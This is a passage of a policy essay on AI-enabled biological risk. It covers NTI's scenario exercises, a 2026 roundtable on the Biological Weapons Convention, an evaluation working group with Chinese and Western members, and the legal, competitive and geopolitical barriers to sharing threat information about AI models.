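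A well-known example is Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, in which Sam Nunn, one of NTI's founders, played the US president. Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes how the designers looked through 34 historical outbreaks and chose the rate of spread from one in Yugoslavia because it would produce a cascading crisis. No decision open to the players could have prevented disaster. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, J. Michael Lane, a former director of the US smallpox eradication programme, objected that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people, whereas Dark Winter assumed ten.

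Dark Winter was still persuasive. Its organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and leading members of Congress, and federal spending on biodefence soon rose rapidly. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that autumn surely contributed more to the increase, but the exercise had helped make the threat vivid to the people who approved the money. NTI's 2025 scenario assumed a much lower rate of spread than Dark Winter had, though its death toll still depended on a severity that its designers chose.

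Vivid scenarios can also mislead people who didn't take part in the exercise. NTI's 2021 exercise featured a fictional monkeypox outbreak that began in May 2022. When a real outbreak appeared that same month, social media users took the exercise as proof that the outbreak had been planned. Full Fact's *Monkeypox simulation event doesn't mean outbreak was planned* (2022) found no evidence for this. NTI had to explain that the timing was a coincidence and that the exercise was not about monkeypox specifically.

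There is still a good case for holding such exercises, because nobody has data on AI-assisted pandemics and it would be wrong to wait for one to provide it. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, argue that games let researchers study rare events for which evidence is hard to observe. Goldblum and Reddie also think a single game can help explore a problem and identify what decision-makers would need to know. NTI's exercise did some of this by exposing a disagreement about punishment and suggesting that managed access deserved more work, which NTI has since done.

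*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that exercises also improve participants' knowledge and confidence and help organisations find gaps in their plans. There is much less evidence on how they affect performance in real emergencies. Of the 15 studies the paper reviewed, only six reported enough detail to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Most of this research also concerns health agencies and emergency workers who practise their own procedures. The people in Munich had no shared plan to practise, so the main benefit there was getting senior figures to take the problem seriously, which NTI has said is the purpose of the exercises.

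### The 2026 roundtable

NTI held a roundtable on the BWC in Munich in February 2026. The 2025 participants had thought the treaty too slow and too short of technical expertise to deal with AI. According to NTI (2026), the new group discussed how to modernise the treaty. New technologies were making it harder for states to trust that others were complying, and the treaty's members had few means to respond. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a reform, and the treaty has little institutional support.

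The group discussed AI partly as a remedy for the BWC's lack of a verification system, and considered proposals to use it to help check whether states were complying. It also wanted stronger transparency measures and a larger role for private industry. The group aimed to shape a strategy for the treaty's Tenth Review Conference in 2027, where the consensus rule will still apply. NTI does not name the participants or mention its own Forum in its account of the discussion.

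## Whether such a forum can share threat information

In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI announced a working group of people who test AI models for dangerous biological capabilities in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. SecureBio, an American biosecurity nonprofit, gives technical advice. Experts from rival countries can do a good deal of useful work in the group, but its rules exclude all threat information.

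### The working group on evaluation practice

Two evaluators can test the same model and get different results. For example, NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) notes that setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max" can change its score, and evaluators do not always report which setting they used. Readers may then mistake a difference between tests for a difference between models. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained that testing lags behind the models and that uncertainty in biological data makes it hard to set credible baselines.

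The group plans to work out what evaluators must hold constant, or at least report, before anyone compares their results. It also wants common terms for three types of study. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do on specified tasks. A safeguard evaluation tests whether protections stop the model from giving harmful help, and a good result does not mean that the underlying model lacks the capability. An uplift study compares people who have AI with people who do not, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did. None of these studies measures biological risk directly. To measure that risk, evaluators also need to specify who the attacker is, what the attacker would do and which obstacle the AI would remove.

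NTI expects the group to produce a research agenda, a classification of evaluations, a reporting template and an exercise. In the exercise, members will decide what the same finding means for a model's safeguards and release. If they disagree, they can check whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or had different thresholds for action. The exercise could help with the complaint Teran heard, that nobody could say how to respond to a given score. But the group will not test or certify models, and its guidance will be voluntary.

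Members join by invitation, and NTI does not publish their names. They can repeat what they hear in meetings but cannot identify the speaker. Everything they discuss must already be lawfully public, and they must keep their analysis "high-level and non-operational". They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, weaknesses of particular models, laboratory protocols, or restricted information, even with the names removed.

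These rules probably make it much easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet. They can admit that a published test was weak without embarrassing their employers, and nobody has to trust a competitor with a secret. But threat information is by definition unpublished, so a member who had just learned that a safeguard had failed could not mention it, even in outline.

The group could still make other people's warnings more useful. A developer's warning that a model has reached a worrying level of capability means little to someone who measures that capability differently.

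### Why threat information is hard to share

The critics cited here discuss information sharing, voluntary safeguards or US–Chinese relations in general, not NTI's Forum, but most of their arguments also apply to it.

A description of how a safeguard failed helps developers fix their own, but it also helps anyone who wants to break one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI companies, has therefore proposed three tiers for the results of biological evaluations. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) explains that companies would publish some information, share some only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. The companies also worry about attention hazards, where a warning, even a vague one, can point people towards a danger they had not considered.

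Government testers make a similar distinction. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's argument that evaluators should be open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but use "selective disclosure" to protect sensitive datasets and ways of defeating safeguards.

Developers can share information about a hazard with a few people without publishing it, but somebody has to choose and vet those people. NTI's Forum has more than 25 members in many countries, which is a large group to trust with confidential information.

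Developers also have legal reasons to withhold threat information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Competition law is a particular concern because regulators can treat private exchanges between rivals as collusion. Companies will also share less if telling a forum triggers a duty to report to a regulator.

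Export controls also complicate sharing when members live in different countries. NTI bars the working group from exchanging "technical data or technology". Both terms appear in US export rules, which generally do not cover published information. NTI does not explain the ban, but a group limited to public material avoids much of the legal uncertainty that worried the 2023 interviewees.

Lawyers can solve some of these problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with companies' experts and lawyers to define what the companies could share and to establish legal protections. The agreement is good evidence that competition law need not prevent sharing. However, all the companies are American or belong to an American company, so it provides little evidence about whether a developer could send a dangerous finding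 to Beijing.

### Rivalry between the United States and China

Trust can be fragile even between allies. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, until US officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), Anthropic then restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The article also reports President Trump's view that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

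The US government reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Still, since it hesitated to let Britain see a model first, it is unlikely to want American companies to describe unreleased models to a group with Chinese members.

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk directly. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that September, they announced an AI dialogue, with a meeting due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Prescott (2026) complained in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action.

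Details of the channel were still unclear in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should follow an alert. It also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack.

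NTI published *Trump-Xi Summit* during the summit, before the leaders announced the results. In it, Nathan Paxton of NTI's biosecurity programme argued that the rivalry between the United States and China could itself increase the danger from biological weapons. He drew on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who found that leaders tend to assume the worst about rivals and that suspicion spreads from one subject to another. If the United States pursued superiority in AI and shut China out, Beijing might start to suspect the United States of wanting a biological weapon too. Paxton does not show that Chinese leaders think this, but if he is right, contact between the two countries could reduce the danger even if neither side shared any threat information.

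He also gives an example of why cases of misuse would be hard to discuss. When Anthropic judged whether suspicious users meant harm, it considered their research, whether they had hidden their identity, and their country of origin. An American company might not want to explain that judgement to Chinese colleagues.

Former US officials who support official talks, quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), said that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect gives Americans good reason to attend and the Chinese participants good reason to say very little.

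The more promising suggestion is to start with information nobody needs to hide. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, though distrust could slow even those. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also favours talks but opposes binding commitments, and the Munich participants were similarly reluctant to create a formal regime. The R Street paper says an earlier dialogue suffered because diplomats took the place of engineers and scientists. NTI's working group fits this advice well because it consists of technical experts comparing public methods.

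### What a voluntary body can do

Raj Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, criticises a voluntary accord between Trump and AI companies because it mostly leaves the companies to decide when a risk has become serious. He wants independent evaluators to test models before release, "not voluntary company disclosures".

In 2023, bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. Panjabi advised against alerting the president immediately because his team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained spread between people. He wants similar triggers for AI, each with an agreed response. Someone other than NTI's Forum would have to enforce them, as with the red lines discussed in Munich.

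The Frontier Model Forum replies that sharing and reporting serve different purposes. A reporting law requires a company to tell the authorities about a defined type of incident. Voluntary sharing is better for near misses and early signs that fall below the legal threshold, and a very broad law could discourage such sharing. AI companies have an interest in narrow reporting duties, but the distinction is sensible. Panjabi's argument is a reason not to rely on a forum alone, but it doesn't rule out using one alongside independent testing.

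Academic developers are a harder problem. In *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND said that open biological tools and data, including those from universities, worried her more than the proprietary ones that drug companies already restrict. The makers of open tools are scattered across many institutions, and some have no security team that could receive a warning. Guerra suggests tiered access to the data most relevant to misuse. Whoever holds the data could then refuse developers access, whereas NTI's Forum can only try to persuade them.

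### Narrower channels

The 2023 interviewees suggested that security agencies, a restricted group of trusted developers, or an independent mechanism could handle hazardous information. Rough equivalents of all three now exist outside NTI's Forum.

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which its member companies signed in March 2025, comes closest to a trusted circle. As of May 2026 the members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sharing is voluntary and covers three types of information: weaknesses in models and safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including biological ones. Recipients can use the information only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations or detecting misuse.

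The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that member companies exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and developed resources for handling prompts with both legitimate and harmful biological uses. It also says the sharing supported companies' safety work, but it describes no specific case that an outsider could check. The Frontier Model Forum plans to invite other frontier companies to share information and to build channels to governments.

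The argument for a narrow scope is persuasive. A small group can put the people who fix safeguards in direct contact with each other, while a broad one may send them a lot of information they cannot use. But a small group also leaves Chinese companies, university developers and most biosecurity experts without the threat information it shares.

Government institutes can learn more, because a developer can let their staff test the model itself. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) also commits the British and Canadian institutes to share information on frontier AI risks and capabilities and to explore coordinated evaluations. A wider network, founded in 2024, includes nine countries and the European Union, but not China. One US aim in the network is to "counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,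 Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), so China is unlikely to join soon.

The network has published guidance on making evaluations comparable, which overlaps with what NTI's working group plans to do. NTI adds a focus on biology and a connection to Chinese evaluators. Its own advisers also share information through government. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* mentions a national security briefing on frontier model capabilities and a separate one for staff at the US institute.

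IBBIS, which NTI developed, is the nearest thing to an independent mechanism. In 2025 Microsoft researchers and their colleagues published the study behind the DNA-screening patches that Jordan describes. They left the most sensitive data and code out of the paper and put IBBIS in charge of access. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must explain who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Experts review their requests, and successful applicants agree to conditions on the material's use.

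This arrangement lets outside scientists check the work without giving everyone the means to misuse it. But it covers a finished study on one subject, and a developer with an urgent problem could not wait for colleagues to apply for access.

### One finding, traced through the channels

Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can help with a difficult stage of dangerous biological work. The developer could disclose only this finding, also describe how its staff tested the model, or go further and share the prompts and answers that demonstrate the capability. Each additional disclosure would be more useful to the recipient but more harmful if it leaked.

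| Channel | Who could hear | How much they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government testers | Potentially everything, including access to the model |
| Frontier Model Forum | The other five companies, if the developer is a member | The capability and how to test for it |
| US–Chinese incident channel | Chinese officials, if Washington chose to tell them | Unclear, as the governments have not published criteria |
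| IBBIS | Vetted researchers, if IBBIS agreed to hold the data | Sensitive details, in tiers |
| NTI's working group | Its members, after publication | Only what the developer had made public |

The developer would do well to start with the institute, because government testers do not sell a competing model and can check whether the result is real. If the developer were American, the US government might again ask to be told first.

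The other companies need a warning because their next models may have the same capability. They could run the developer's test on their own models, and the agreement would forbid them to use what they learned for commercial purposes. But the developer would have to tell its competitors how capable its unreleased model was, and it could decide to say nothing.

China would probably hear nothing at this stage. A worrying test result may not count as an incident, because nobody has misused the model or lost control of it. American officials who wanted to warn China would still have to decide whether the warning was worth revealing what an American model could do. IBBIS would not help much either, unless the finding concerned DNA screening or IBBIS expanded its present arrangement.

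NTI's working group would receive the warning last, only after the developer had published a summary that anyone could read. Members could then discuss whether the test was sound and how evaluators elsewhere should look for the same capability. That would be useful to Chinese evaluators, who are not part of the company agreement or the institutes' network.

A university laboratory that made the same discovery about a biological design tool could not use the companies' agreement, and it might not know whom to call at a government institute. The forum NTI proposed in 2023 would have given it somewhere to raise its concerns. A confidential contact could do this by putting the laboratory in touch with the right institute, so the forum would not need to circulate the dangerous details among its members.
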